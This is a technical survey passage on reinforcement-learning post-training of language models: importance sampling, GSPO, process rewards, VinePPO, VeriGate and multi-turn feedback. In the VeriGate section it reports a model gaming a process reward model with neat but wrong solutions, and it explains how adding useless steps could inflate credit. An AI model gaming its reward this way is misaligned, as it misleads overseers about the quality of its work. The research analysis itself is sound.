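Training on old responses requires a correction for the change in policy. The standard correction, importance sampling, gives more weight to responses that are more likely under the current policy than under the old one. Even fresh responses may need a correction, because developers usually generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and small numerical differences between the two lead to slightly different probabilities.

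A program can apply the correction to each response or to each token, and the two views lead to different calculations. Suppose the old policy in the four-response example was uniform, with an average reward of 1, and we want to know how well we can estimate a new policy's average reward from the old responses. The new policy starts with A 80% of the time and follows A with B 80% of the time, so its true average reward is 1.48.

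The ratios for whole responses are 0.64 for AA, 2.56 for AB, and 0.4 each for BA and BB. Weighting the old rewards by these ratios gives exactly 1.48. With token ratios, the estimate accounts for the new policy writing B after A more often, which raises the average reward after A by 0.6. But only half of the old responses begin with A, so the estimated gain is 0.3 and the total is 1.30. Token ratios correct for how often the new policy chooses each token at a given point in the text, but not for how often it reaches that point.

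Han and Hu make the same distinction for gradients. Whole-response ratios give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true objective, while token ratios do so for a substitute objective in which the unfinished texts still come from the old policy. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) bounds the gap between the two objectives by 2A_max(Σε_t)², where A_max is the largest possible advantage and ε_t is the largest change in next-token probabilities at position t, measured by total variation distance. If ε_t is 0.001 everywhere, the bound is 0.08 A_max for 200 tokens, but for 2,000 tokens it is 8 A_max, which is too large to guarantee anything.

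Whole-response ratios can have high variance because they multiply the ratios of all the tokens. If each token of a 200-token response has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 7.3, although no single token comes near a clipping limit of 1.2. If each token of another 200-token response has a ratio of 0.99, the product is about 0.13. The first response gets about 55 times the weight of the second, even though each token's probability changed by only 1%. When responses are thousands of tokens long, a few of them can dominate a batch.

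*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) bounds how far the two gradients can differ for a single response. The bound is proportional to e^D − 1, where D is the sum of the absolute values of the log token ratios. In the example with ratios of 1.01, e^D − 1 is 6.3, and the bound is almost exact, because the whole-response method weights each token by 7.3 and the token method by 1.01. If half the ratios were 1.01 and half 0.99, the bound would be about the same, but the product of the ratios would be 0.99 and the two methods would nearly agree.

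With clipping, adding a constant to every reward can also change the average gradient. At the first token of the example, taken alone, the old policy chose A half the time and the new one chooses it 80% of the time. With the correct ratios of 1.6 and 0.4, adding 10 to every reward leaves the average gradient for A's logit unchanged. If the program caps the larger ratio at 1.2, the same addition shifts that gradient by −0.4. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift, but Han and Hu find that with token ratios the resulting estimate is still generally biased.

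#### Group Sequence Policy Optimization

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the reward applies to a whole response, so the correction should too. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they blame GRPO's token ratios for training runs that collapsed and could not be rescued. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio per response:

s = [π(y|x)/π_old(y|x)]^(1/T)

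where T is the number of tokens. The exponent makes s the geometric mean of the token ratios, so in the 200-token example it is 1.01, not 7.3. GSPO clips s as PPO clips a token ratio, but with limits of only 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. At 1.01, the response is far outside, and if it has a positive advantage, all 200 tokens drop out of the update.

Taking the root controls the variance, but importance sampling with s is then no longer exact. The limit also lets the probability of a longer response change more. At an average ratio of 1.0004, a 200-token response becomes 1.08 times as probable, and a 2,000-token response 2.2 times.

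They go too far when they object that a token ratio can't correct the distribution of next tokens because it relies on a single sample from it. A ratio from one sample is noisy, but the noise averages out over many responses, and Han and Hu's result shows that the average is the right one for the substitute objective. A whole-response ratio also relies on one sample, from a distribution over far more possibilities.

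Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks that included competition mathematics and programming. GSPO learned more than GRPO from the same amount of computation, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The model was a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network, called experts. After each update, about 10% of the experts used for the same response changed, so individual token probabilities fluctuated. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed an extra procedure, Routing Replay, that holds the choice of experts fixed.

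GSPO's gains may come from its clipping rather than from using the ratio as a weight. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO with and without this weight, keeping the clipping in both cases, and the learning curves mostly overlapped.

Five months after GSPO, Zheng and colleagues, an overlapping team, defended token ratios in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. They write each token ratio as 1 + δ_t. If the δ_t are small enough, their product is close to 1 + Σδ_t, and the gradient of the token-level objective approximates the gradient of the true objective. For 10 tokens with ratios of 1.01 each, the approximation gives 1.10, which is correct to two decimal places. For 200 such tokens, it gives 3, while the actual product is about 7.3.

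They tested this on math problems with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. When every response was fresh, a plain policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method and gave the best results. Without the correction for numerical differences between the two pieces of software, training soon collapsed. Dividing by length kept training stable but lowered the final performance. When they reused each batch for several updates, they needed both clipping and Routing Replay to avoid an early collapse.

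Three papers from 2026 propose compromises. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* builds on both GRPO and GSPO, because token ratios vary so much on long tasks that clipping may hold back learning. *HISPO* criticizes GSPO for treating a whole chain of reasoning as one unit, and applies the correction to segments instead. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* proposes a gentler alternative to GSPO's hard clipping and reports that the variety of a model's output shrinks fastest under GRPO. All these methods address the same problem, but they differ in how they trade bias against noise when the responses come from an outdated policy.

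### Is this still reinforcement learning?

Samineni and colleagues think that the equivalence between the two models reveals a weakness in the way researchers train reasoning models. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In the usual token-level MDP, the state is just the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each token leads to the next state with certainty.
2. A program checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. There is no other reward.
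3. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same share of the credit.
4. The problem is therefore a contextual bandit, and writing tokens is only a way of assembling one large action.
5. With two possible rewards, GRPO has only two advantages for each prompt, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Without the KL penalty, and while no ratio reaches the clipping limit, its update raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones, with a weight for each group.
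6. This amounts to filtered supervised fine-tuning, in which the model generates answers, a program sorts them, and the model trains on the results.

The fourth step restates the equivalence and follows from the first two steps alone, so it doesn't require equal credit across tokens. The problem doesn't impose equal credit either. PPO gives different tokens different advantages in the same MDP, and the exact solution of the four-response example assigns positive credit to the first token of AA and negative credit to the second.

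REINFORCE also gives every token in a response the same weight, so equal credit is not a mistake. The gradient estimate is noisy because good tokens in a wrong answer are penalized along with bad ones, but the errors cancel over many samples.

The last step is correct as algebra, but "supervised fine-tuning" is a loose name for a method that also trains against wrong answers. Samineni and colleagues weight right answers by 0.5 and wrong ones by −0.5, which is the reward minus 0.5, so their method is REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of 0.5. Training only on right answers corresponds to a baseline of 0, and training only against wrong answers to a baseline of 1. The baseline doesn't affect the average gradient, so apart from length division and clipping, all three methods move the policy in the same average direction on each prompt. Any differences in results must come mostly from noise and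 from how much weight each prompt gets.

Their experiments partly bear this out. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, in which the model combines three or four numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. The program sampled five answers per problem and ignored problems where all five were right or all five were wrong. Accuracy on the test sets, in per cent, was:

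| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.87 | 78.24 | 37.73 | 71.43 |
| Right and wrong answers | 55.72 | 76.37 | 37.86 | 65.89 |
| Right answers only | 51.71 | 74.98 | 44.01 | 53.57 |
| Wrong answers only | 55.27 | 76.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On GSM8K, training on right and wrong answers comes within two points of GRPO. On Countdown with the larger model, it is 5.5 points behind, and training only against wrong answers fails completely. Lowering the probability of one wrong answer helps only if that probability moves to better answers, and a model that rarely succeeds has many other wrong answers it could move to. The methods can also differ on new tasks. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B models scored 34.0% on a harder mathematics test with GRPO and 49.4% with training on right and wrong answers, compared with 40.8% before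 training. The researchers call the two methods comparable, which is fair for GSM8K but less so elsewhere.

GSM8K may also be too easy a test of the claim. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model already specialised in mathematics, reportedly scored 0.07 before training on right and wrong answers and 83.7 afterwards. The low initial score suggests that the checker was rejecting the format of the model's answers, and almost any method can teach a format.

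The same objection to calling the methods equivalent is stronger when rewards aren't simply right or wrong. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with RAFT, which trains only on the best of the sampled responses. With two samples per prompt, RLOO's win rate averaged 61.3% and RAFT's 56.1%. Adding noise to the rewards also hurt RAFT more than RLOO, because noise can give a bad response the highest score.

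#### Growth in length

Reasoning models often write longer answers as training goes on, and DeepSeek presented this as a sign that R1 was learning to reflect on and check its own work. Samineni and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer among its tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

To test this, they separated right from wrong answers while training the 1.5B model on Countdown. Under GRPO, right answers became only slightly longer, while wrong answers became shorter at first and then much longer. The same happened with training on both right and wrong answers, but not with training on right answers only, which never applies a penalty.

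Wrong answers may instead grow longer late in training because they come from harder problems, which call for more work. The run that used only right answers is evidence against this, because it also left the harder problems unsolved, but its wrong answers didn't grow longer. However, that run solved fewer problems overall, so the comparison is imperfect, and it covers only one small model on one task.

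The paper names both equal credit and length scaling, but if the explanation is right, only the division by length causes the bias. With equal credit and no division, each token of a wrong answer gets the full penalty, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. Length bias would therefore be a feature of GRPO's loss, and removing the division would eliminate it without changing the MDP. Answers could still grow longer if longer reasoning earned more reward.

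### Giving the model a state

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, change the first part of that argument, the use of the whole text as the state. In chess, the position on the board is nearly all you need to choose a move, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A language model that sees only the opening position and a list of moves has to work out the current position, and it also has to learn that lists leading to the same position call for the same reply.

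A combination lock that takes ten correct choices in a row illustrates the problem. Each choice has two options, and a mistake sends the player back to the start. A small network that saw its current position in the sequence learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, but a network that saw only its past actions hadn't opened the lock after 800,000.

They then trained language models with GRPO on three puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (filling a grid with numbers that satisfy inequality signs). The model made one move at a time and received a reward of 1 only for solving the puzzle. The average success rates, in per cent, over 128 attempts per puzzle were:

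| Model and what it sees | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, starting board and moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, all boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, current board | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, starting board and moves | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, all boards and moves | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, current board | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |

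Showing the model the board usually gives most of the improvement. Removing the history then helps further, even though it leaves the model with less information.

The equivalence still holds, because the starting board and the moves determine the current board. A policy that sees only the moves could in principle play just as well, and we can still treat a complete list of moves as a single action with a single reward. The best achievable score is the same, but learning to reach it is much harder, because a real network has to generalise from the texts it has seen.

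Yuan and Xie's theoretical result supports the same conclusion. Their bound for a policy that sees only actions depends on how well training covers the best policy's action sequences. The number of these can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and ten two-way choices already give 1,024. The bound for a policy that sees the state depends on coverage of state-action pairs, and the lock has only 20 of these. If a learned model predicts each new state and is wrong with probability ε_P, the bound gains a term of 2H³ε_P for H steps. With ten steps, keeping that term under 0.1 requires an error rate below 1 in 20,000.

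Better credit for individual moves can't fully make up for leaving out the board. Yuan and Xie also gave both types of model the true advantage of every move, computed by a puzzle-solving program. With Qwen3-4B on Futoshiki, the model scored 54.8% when given only the moves and 64.8% when given the board, a far smaller gap than before. But with Qwen2.5-3B on an easier version of Sokoban, it scored 0.2% with only the moves and 94.2% with the board. These runs skipped the initial supervised training, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

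The separate state may help ordinary reasoning models less than it helped in the puzzles, because Yuan and Xie didn't let the models think in writing before each move. They note that when a model can think in writing, it often writes out future boards, which gives it much of what the separate state provides. During testing, a second language model predicted the board.

The method also needs a suitable state. For debugging, Yuan and Xie suggest the current code and its error messages; for a proof, the results established so far; and for revision, the latest draft. It is less clear what could replace the text of a half-finished letter, because the next sentence may depend on the tone of the first.

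## Which part of a response earned the reward

Premise 2 treats a response as one indivisible action. The forty-line proof in its test case has a mistake in line 23 and receives a reward of 0, so REINFORCE lowers the probability of every line, including the 22 correct lines before the mistake.

These errors cancel over many samples, but it can take hundreds of them. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and only a fully correct solution earns a reward of 1. The success rate is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, which serves as the baseline. When the model gets step 6 right, the whole solution succeeds with probability 0.9⁹, or 0.387. In the other 61% of cases, another step is wrong, and training makes the correct step 6 less likely. The average credit for getting step 6 right is about +0.039, but the credit in any one sample is either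 0.651 or −0.349. It takes about 630 correct versions of step 6 before the average is twice its standard error.

An outcome reward scores the finished response, while process rewards score its intermediate steps. An accurate process reward could mark a step as correct after a single sample. Process rewards might therefore speed up learning, depending on where the step scores come from and how accurate they are.

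### Searching with a score for every token

Zhong and colleagues offer a theorem in favour of finer rewards. They assume one prompt, a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of H tokens, with scores from an expert model such as GPT-4. Each token's score is the logarithm of the probability the expert assigns to it given the text so far. These scores add up to the response's score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the expert would write the whole response. The learner submits a response, receives either the total or all the token scores, and tries to find the response with the highest total.

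Suppose the expert gives some response a probability of at least A^(−ξ). Zhong and colleagues state that the search takes A^H queries with whole-response scores, but only A^min(ξ+1, H) with token scores. With A = 2, H = 10 and ξ = 2, that is 1,024 queries compared with 8.

Token scores help because a response can't be more probable than its opening. With ξ = 2, the best response has probability at least 0.25. If the learner finds from one query that the expert gives the opening AB probability only 0.1, it can rule out all 256 responses that begin with AB.

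However, the proof undercounts the openings that the learner may have to rule out. Suppose the expert almost always writes one particular response. A learner who gets the first token wrong finds out which first token is right, but learns nothing about what should follow it. If the learner keeps guessing wrong, each query settles only one more token, and the search takes ten queries instead of eight. Counting the openings of every length gives a safe bound of H × A^(ξ+1), or 80 queries. That is still far below 1,024, and it grows linearly with the length of the response instead of exponentially.

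The premises are a bigger problem than the count, because the learner gets exact token scores from an expert that already knows the best response. A developer with such an expert could ask it to write the answer. If the expert gives a response a probability of 0.25, eight samples from the expert would include that response about 90% of the time.

The learner also starts with no policy, whereas RLHF starts with a model that already writes sensible text. If that model produces the best response one time in 50, 50 samples will include it once on average, no matter how many other token strings are possible.

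### Token rewards from a DPO model

In practice, Zhong and colleagues get their token scores from DPO. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a separate model with DPO. It then runs PPO with a reward for each token of

β₁ log[π_dpo(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)]

minus the usual KL penalty. The last token also earns the score from an ordinary reward model. At DPO's exact optimum, the log-ratio is the token's advantage, so it already takes into account where the token is likely to lead.

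The researchers trained a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, RTO scored 27.0 and PPO scored 19.5 after length control, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

This comparison changes more than the timing of the reward. RTO has an extra signal from the DPO model, and its ordinary reward model has 1 billion parameters, while PPO's has 8 billion. Several variants help to separate these effects. Arena-Hard is a second automatic benchmark, here with a correction for style:

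| Method | When the learned reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | At the last token | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | At every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO's rewards, grouped | At the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO's rewards, delayed | At the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO with DPO's total subtracted | At every token | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The second and fourth rows give any response the same total reward and differ only in timing. Delaying the reward lowers the results by 5.9 and 7.2 points. In the last row, the program subtracts the sum of the DPO rewards at the final token, so the total is just the ordinary reward model's score. The results are still about as good as RTO's, so the gain doesn't come from DPO's contribution to the total.

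The DPO model still provides information about which tokens deserve credit. Spreading the reward model's score evenly over the tokens would also make the reward more frequent, but it would not show which tokens were good. The experiment shows that PPO benefits from a second model's estimates of credit, as we would expect if PPO's own value network is inaccurate.

### Working out step rewards from totals

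A learner can sometimes infer step rewards without seeing any. Suppose a driver records only the total time of each trip across a bridge. Road A followed by road C takes 30 minutes, A followed by D takes 35, and B followed by C takes 40. She can predict, without trying it, that B followed by D will take 45 minutes, as long as C and D each take the same time whichever road she took to the bridge.

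Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turn this idea into a theorem about fixed datasets. Their learner sees the states and actions of n attempts but only the total reward of each. It fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the observed totals. For any new policy, the error in its estimated value is then at most of the order of

H^(3/2) √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

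where H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C is the state-action coverage: the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the data include it. The learner can then pass the fitted step rewards to any algorithm that needs them.

In an MDP, once we know the state, what happens before it is independent of what happens after it. So if the error in the estimated rewards before a state varies from one trajectory to another, the later steps can't be overrated or underrated by the right amount to cancel it each time. A small error in the total reward therefore means that the errors on each side of a frequently visited state are nearly constant across the trajectories that pass through it.

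The benefit can be exponential. Suppose a route has 20 junctions, with two roads to choose from at each, and the data come from drivers who choose at random. A new policy that always takes the same route follows it about a million (2²⁰) times as often as the drivers do. But it takes each road on that route only twice as often, so C is 2. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem requires H³C/ε² attempts for an error of ε, which is 16,000/ε² here. An analysis based on coverage of whole routes would require about a million divided by ε². For ten junctions, the figures are 2,000/ε² and 1,024/ε², so the new bound helps only on longer routes.

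Jia and colleagues conclude that process rewards have no large statistical advantage when the data cover the relevant states and actions. They attribute any gap seen in practice mostly to the algorithms. They also extend the result to pairwise comparisons, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

This theorem helps little with ordinary text generation, because two different openings never lead to the same state. Covering the final token of a response then means covering the whole response, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-action coverage "essentially reduces to trajectory-level concentrability", their term for coverage of complete attempts. The theorem is more useful when different texts can lead to the same compact state, such as the current board in Yuan and Xie's puzzles.

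The result is therefore compatible with the one by Zhong and colleagues. Jia and colleagues study how much more data a learner needs without step rewards when the dataset already has good coverage, while Zhong and colleagues study how many responses a learner must try when it starts with no data. If we applied Jia and colleagues' theorem to the second problem, using random responses as the data, C would be A^H, so the theorem wouldn't rule out needing exponentially many responses.

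The token scores in that search are also unusually informative, because a low expert probability for an opening limits the probability of everything that could follow. Finer rewards speed up the search only if they help predict what comes later. Most step rewards don't set such a limit. For example, if a proof earns 0 at every line until its conclusion earns 1, seeing all the step rewards adds nothing to seeing the total.

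### How early steps fade from the outcome

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies how much one can learn from an outcome about a much earlier step. The same mathematics applies to a factory that tests only its finished products.

Suppose that a chain of reasoning is either on track or off track, and that each step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other. If one opening is on track and another is off track, their chances of being on track one step later are 95% and 5%, a difference of 0.9. After k steps the difference shrinks to 0.9^k, because the chain that started on track may slip and the one that started off track may recover.

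Emadi measures the difference with the chi-squared divergence, which involves squared differences in probability. In this example, each step leaves at most η = 0.9², or 0.81, of it. If the divergence just after the step in question is Δ², and k steps remain, any test that uses only final outcomes needs at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^k Δ²)

samples to tell a good step from a bad one, where ε is the sum of the two error probabilities. The formula applies when η^k Δ² is at most 1. With Δ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, a step ten places from the end needs at least seven outcomes, and one 50 places from the end needs about 30,000.

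The critical horizon is the greatest distance at which n outcomes could be enough, roughly ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η). With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and 32 if η is 0.7. Intermediate checks shorten the distance. In the 50-step example, one check halfway cuts the minimum from about 30,000 samples to about 160, and four evenly spaced checks cut it to seven. Emadi proves that even spacing is best for the worst-placed step when every step loses information at the same rate.

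If only the final answer counts, this fading matters less than it might seem from the large numbers. In the example, a good opening with 50 steps to go raises the chance of success by only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percentage point, so the step is hard to evaluate because it hardly affects the result. The difficulty is more serious when many small effects add up, or when every line must be valid even if a later step would have corrected the answer by chance.

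Early mistakes can be much easier to detect in a problem where one mistake always ruins the answer. If the model gets each later step right 99% of the time, a sound opening with 50 steps left leads to a correct answer 61% of the time, while a flawed one never does. A few sampled completions of each are enough to tell them apart.

The lower bound also applies only to tests that ignore the intermediate text. A learner that reads this text could first find out which late passages lead to right answers, then judge earlier steps by the passages they lead to. Value networks are designed to do something like this. Emadi argues that networks that predict nearly the same value for every early step may be making the best use of uninformative outcomes, but this follows only if they can't use the intermediate text.

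### Human labels for each step

The most direct way to get process rewards is to have a person label each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had OpenAI's labellers mark steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The training labels stopped at the first mistake, so they gave more information than an outcome label only for wrong solutions, where they also located the error.

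They used the labels to fine-tune a version of GPT-4 as a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Twenty steps at 0.99 give a score of 0.82, but if one of them falls to 0.1, the score drops to 0.08.

The test was to choose the best of many solutions to the same problem. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, well ahead of an outcome reward model and majority voting. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and voting 61.3%.

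The two large reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which the solutions were the same and the large process model replaced human labellers. Process labels gave better results at every dataset size. Part of their advantage over final-answer checks was that those checks give credit to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. When the outcome labels came from the large process model, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

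The model that wrote the solutions was not trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model chose from a fixed set of solutions, so the model that wrote them could not adapt to the reward model's mistakes. The results therefore don't establish how reliable the step scores would be as a training reward. An earlier comparison on school mathematics had found that process and outcome supervision led to similar final performance.

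### Re-sampling from an unfinished response

A program can estimate the value of a step without labels by returning to that point in the text and letting the model continue several times. This is easy with text, because the program only has to feed the unfinished response back into the model. (It can't rewind a person in a conversation.) Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this method to replace PPO's value network:

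1. The model writes a solution, and the program divides it into reasoning steps.
2. At each boundary between steps, the model writes K new continuations.
3. The average reward of the continuations is the estimated value of the text up to that boundary.
4. Every token in a step gets the value after the step minus the value before it as its advantage.

Suppose 30% of continuations that start just before a step succeed, and 90% of those that start just after it succeed. The step gets an advantage of 0.6. If the next step only copies out an equation and the success rate stays at 90%, that step gets zero. If a wrong step then cuts the rate to 10%, it gets −0.8. The program uses the extra continuations only to estimate values and does not train on them directly.

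Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy are valid step rewards. Over a whole solution, they add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt, so the best policy stays the same. In principle, a different model could write the continuations. They also prove that rewarding each step with its estimated value, instead of the change in value, can lead to a worse policy. One danger is that longer solutions can collect more reward just by having more steps. A solution with 20 steps, each with a success probability of 0.8, would collect 16 points, while an equally promising one with five steps would collect four.

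The estimates are unbiased but noisy. With 16 continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.125, so the estimated change between two such points has a standard error of about 0.18. For a 20-step solution, sampling 16 continuations from every boundary also produces about 170 times as much text as the solution itself, although grouping several steps together reduces this.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. They gave every method 64 training responses per question and tuned PPO extensively. VinePPO used the same settings as PPO and differed only in its advantage estimates. It consistently outperformed PPO, RLOO and GRPO. Although its training rounds were generally slower, VinePPO passed the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

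PPO's value networks often gave poor estimates and were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. The comparison changed only the advantage estimates, so it is good evidence that inaccurate credit assignment limited PPO's performance on these tasks. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success, so in many solutions only a few steps should receive much credit.

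Emadi says VinePPO succeeds because it shortens the distance between a step and the outcome, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. A continuation still has to run to the final answer. In the on-track example with 50 steps to go, it would take about 19,000 continuations from each opening to bring the standard error of the comparison down to the half-point difference in success rates.

Emadi also argues that extra continuations soon stop helping because their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, even 500 continuations give only as much information as about five independent ones, and in a small test on school mathematics the correlation was about 0.49. But continuations of the same text have similar outcomes partly because they share its mistakes, and VinePPO is meant to measure the effect of those mistakes. If the program samples each continuation independently, 500 continuations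 give 500 independent measurements of that text's success rate. The correlation matters for estimating the model's performance across many problems.

### Combining answer checks with step scores

Re-sampling doesn't help much when the model almost never succeeds, because all the continuations fail and every step gets an advantage of zero. GRPO has the same problem with whole responses. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight answers in a group fail, and the reward then has no effect on the update. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters had no successes on 45.6% of the problems in one mathematics dataset, and on 39.9% after a full pass of GRPO training.

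VeriGate uses learned step scores only in these cases. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is identical to GRPO. If every answer is wrong, a process reward model scores each step, and a step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. VeriGate then applies GRPO's advantage formula to all the step credits in the group.

The table shows the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics tests, in per cent:

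| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer checks only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Answer checks only (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6 |
| One combined step score per response, on every problem | 10.0 |
| One combined step score per response, only when all answers fail | 26.7 |
| Separate step credits on every problem | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without the sum over later steps | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Agrawal and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. These are averages of the relative gains on each test, so a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on one test counts as 84%. The average scores rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. For the larger model, a rise from 6.67% to 10% on the AIME test counts as 50%, but it represents one more problem solved out of 30.

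Most of the improvement comes from restricting when the step scores apply. With that restriction, a single combined score per response reaches 26.7%. Assigning credit to separate steps adds only 1.1 points, which is weak evidence that finer credit assignment helps.

Using the combined step score on every problem gives the worst result by far. During training on hard problems, the process reward model's scores rose quickly while the proportion of correct answers barely changed. The model being trained had learned to write neatly numbered, plausible solutions that contained basic errors. The process reward model gave these responses an average score of 0.51, while a second one, not used in training, gave them 0.03. For VeriGate, the first model's average was 0.20 and the second's was 0.14. But the two methods had almost the same proportion of correct answers on these problems, 1.7% and 1.6%,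 so VeriGate's higher score from the second model doesn't show that its solutions were more often right.

VeriGate can also be exploited. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every credit in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Their proof doesn't cover a style that adds a little to the score of each step, because a longer solution then collects more. Suppose one wrong solution has five steps, another has ten, and the process reward model scores every step 0.8. The first step of the long solution gets an advantage of 1.94, while the first step of the short one gets only 0.12. A model could therefore learn to add acceptable but useless steps.

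The process reward model is also less reliable on harder problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found that it gave low scores to many correct solutions. VeriGate uses the step scores on problems where every sampled answer fails. These problems tend to be hard, so the scores are most likely to be wrong there.

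## Conversations and tool use

In a conversation, a reply often gets its score before anyone knows what it will lead to, whereas a proof is at least finished when a program scores it. The one-step model excludes this problem by assuming that nothing after the response matters (premise 4).

Suppose a user's request has two equally likely meanings. The model can guess one and answer, which succeeds half the time, or it can ask which one the user means. A labeller who sees only the clarifying question scores it 0.3 because it hasn't helped the user yet, but the conversation then succeeds 90% of the time.

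| Reply | Score on the spot | Chance that the conversation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question | 0.3 | 0.9 |

One-step scoring favours guessing over asking a question, even though asking makes the conversation more likely to succeed. With a KL penalty, it can even make the model ask less often than the reference policy does. If the reference policy asks half the time and β = 0.1, the optimal policy asks only 12% of the time, and the success rate falls from 70% to 55%. If the reward is instead the conversation's outcome, the model asks 98% of the time and succeeds 89% of the time.

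A one-step learner would also choose the question if the labeller scored it 0.9, but nobody can determine that score from the question alone. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) points out that a rater can hardly judge between a question and a direct answer without seeing how the user reacts and what the model does next. The right score also depends on the model. If the model used the user's explanation poorly and succeeded only 40% of the time, guessing would be better.

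### How well models use later turns

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well models use information that arrives in pieces. They split each of 600 complete instructions into short messages. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. In one mathematics problem, the first message asks how long a boy will take to get ready for a snowball fight, and later messages give the number of snowballs he wants, how many he makes in an hour and how fast they melt. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

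Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over the conversation than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved 95% of the original score, so splitting the instruction lost little information.

Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times and compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, with the 90th percentile falling by 16% on average, but the gap between the two percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to answer too early, make assumptions about missing details and then build on their own mistaken answers.

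In this experiment, an early wrong guess did harm through the text it left in the conversation. The guess itself carried no direct penalty, because the simulated user kept revealing pieces and the model could try again. When the user restated every piece in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. The same pieces in a single message, with no earlier conversation, gave 90.9%. The earlier turns therefore lowered the average by about 14 points, even though the final message contained all the information.

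These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even frontier models still have the gap. They narrow it by training one copy of a model, which receives the task over several turns, to match another copy, the teacher, which sees the whole task at once. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reach 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

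One-step preference training could explain the gap, since it rewards a confident early answer, but neither paper establishes this. Laban and Hayashi tested finished models and didn't vary how developers had trained them. A model could also learn to answer early from pretraining text or written demonstrations.

### Training only the last reply

The usual way to fit a conversation into the one-step model is to treat everything up to the user's latest message as one long prompt and train only the reply. Rafailov and colleagues used their recorded dialogues this way.

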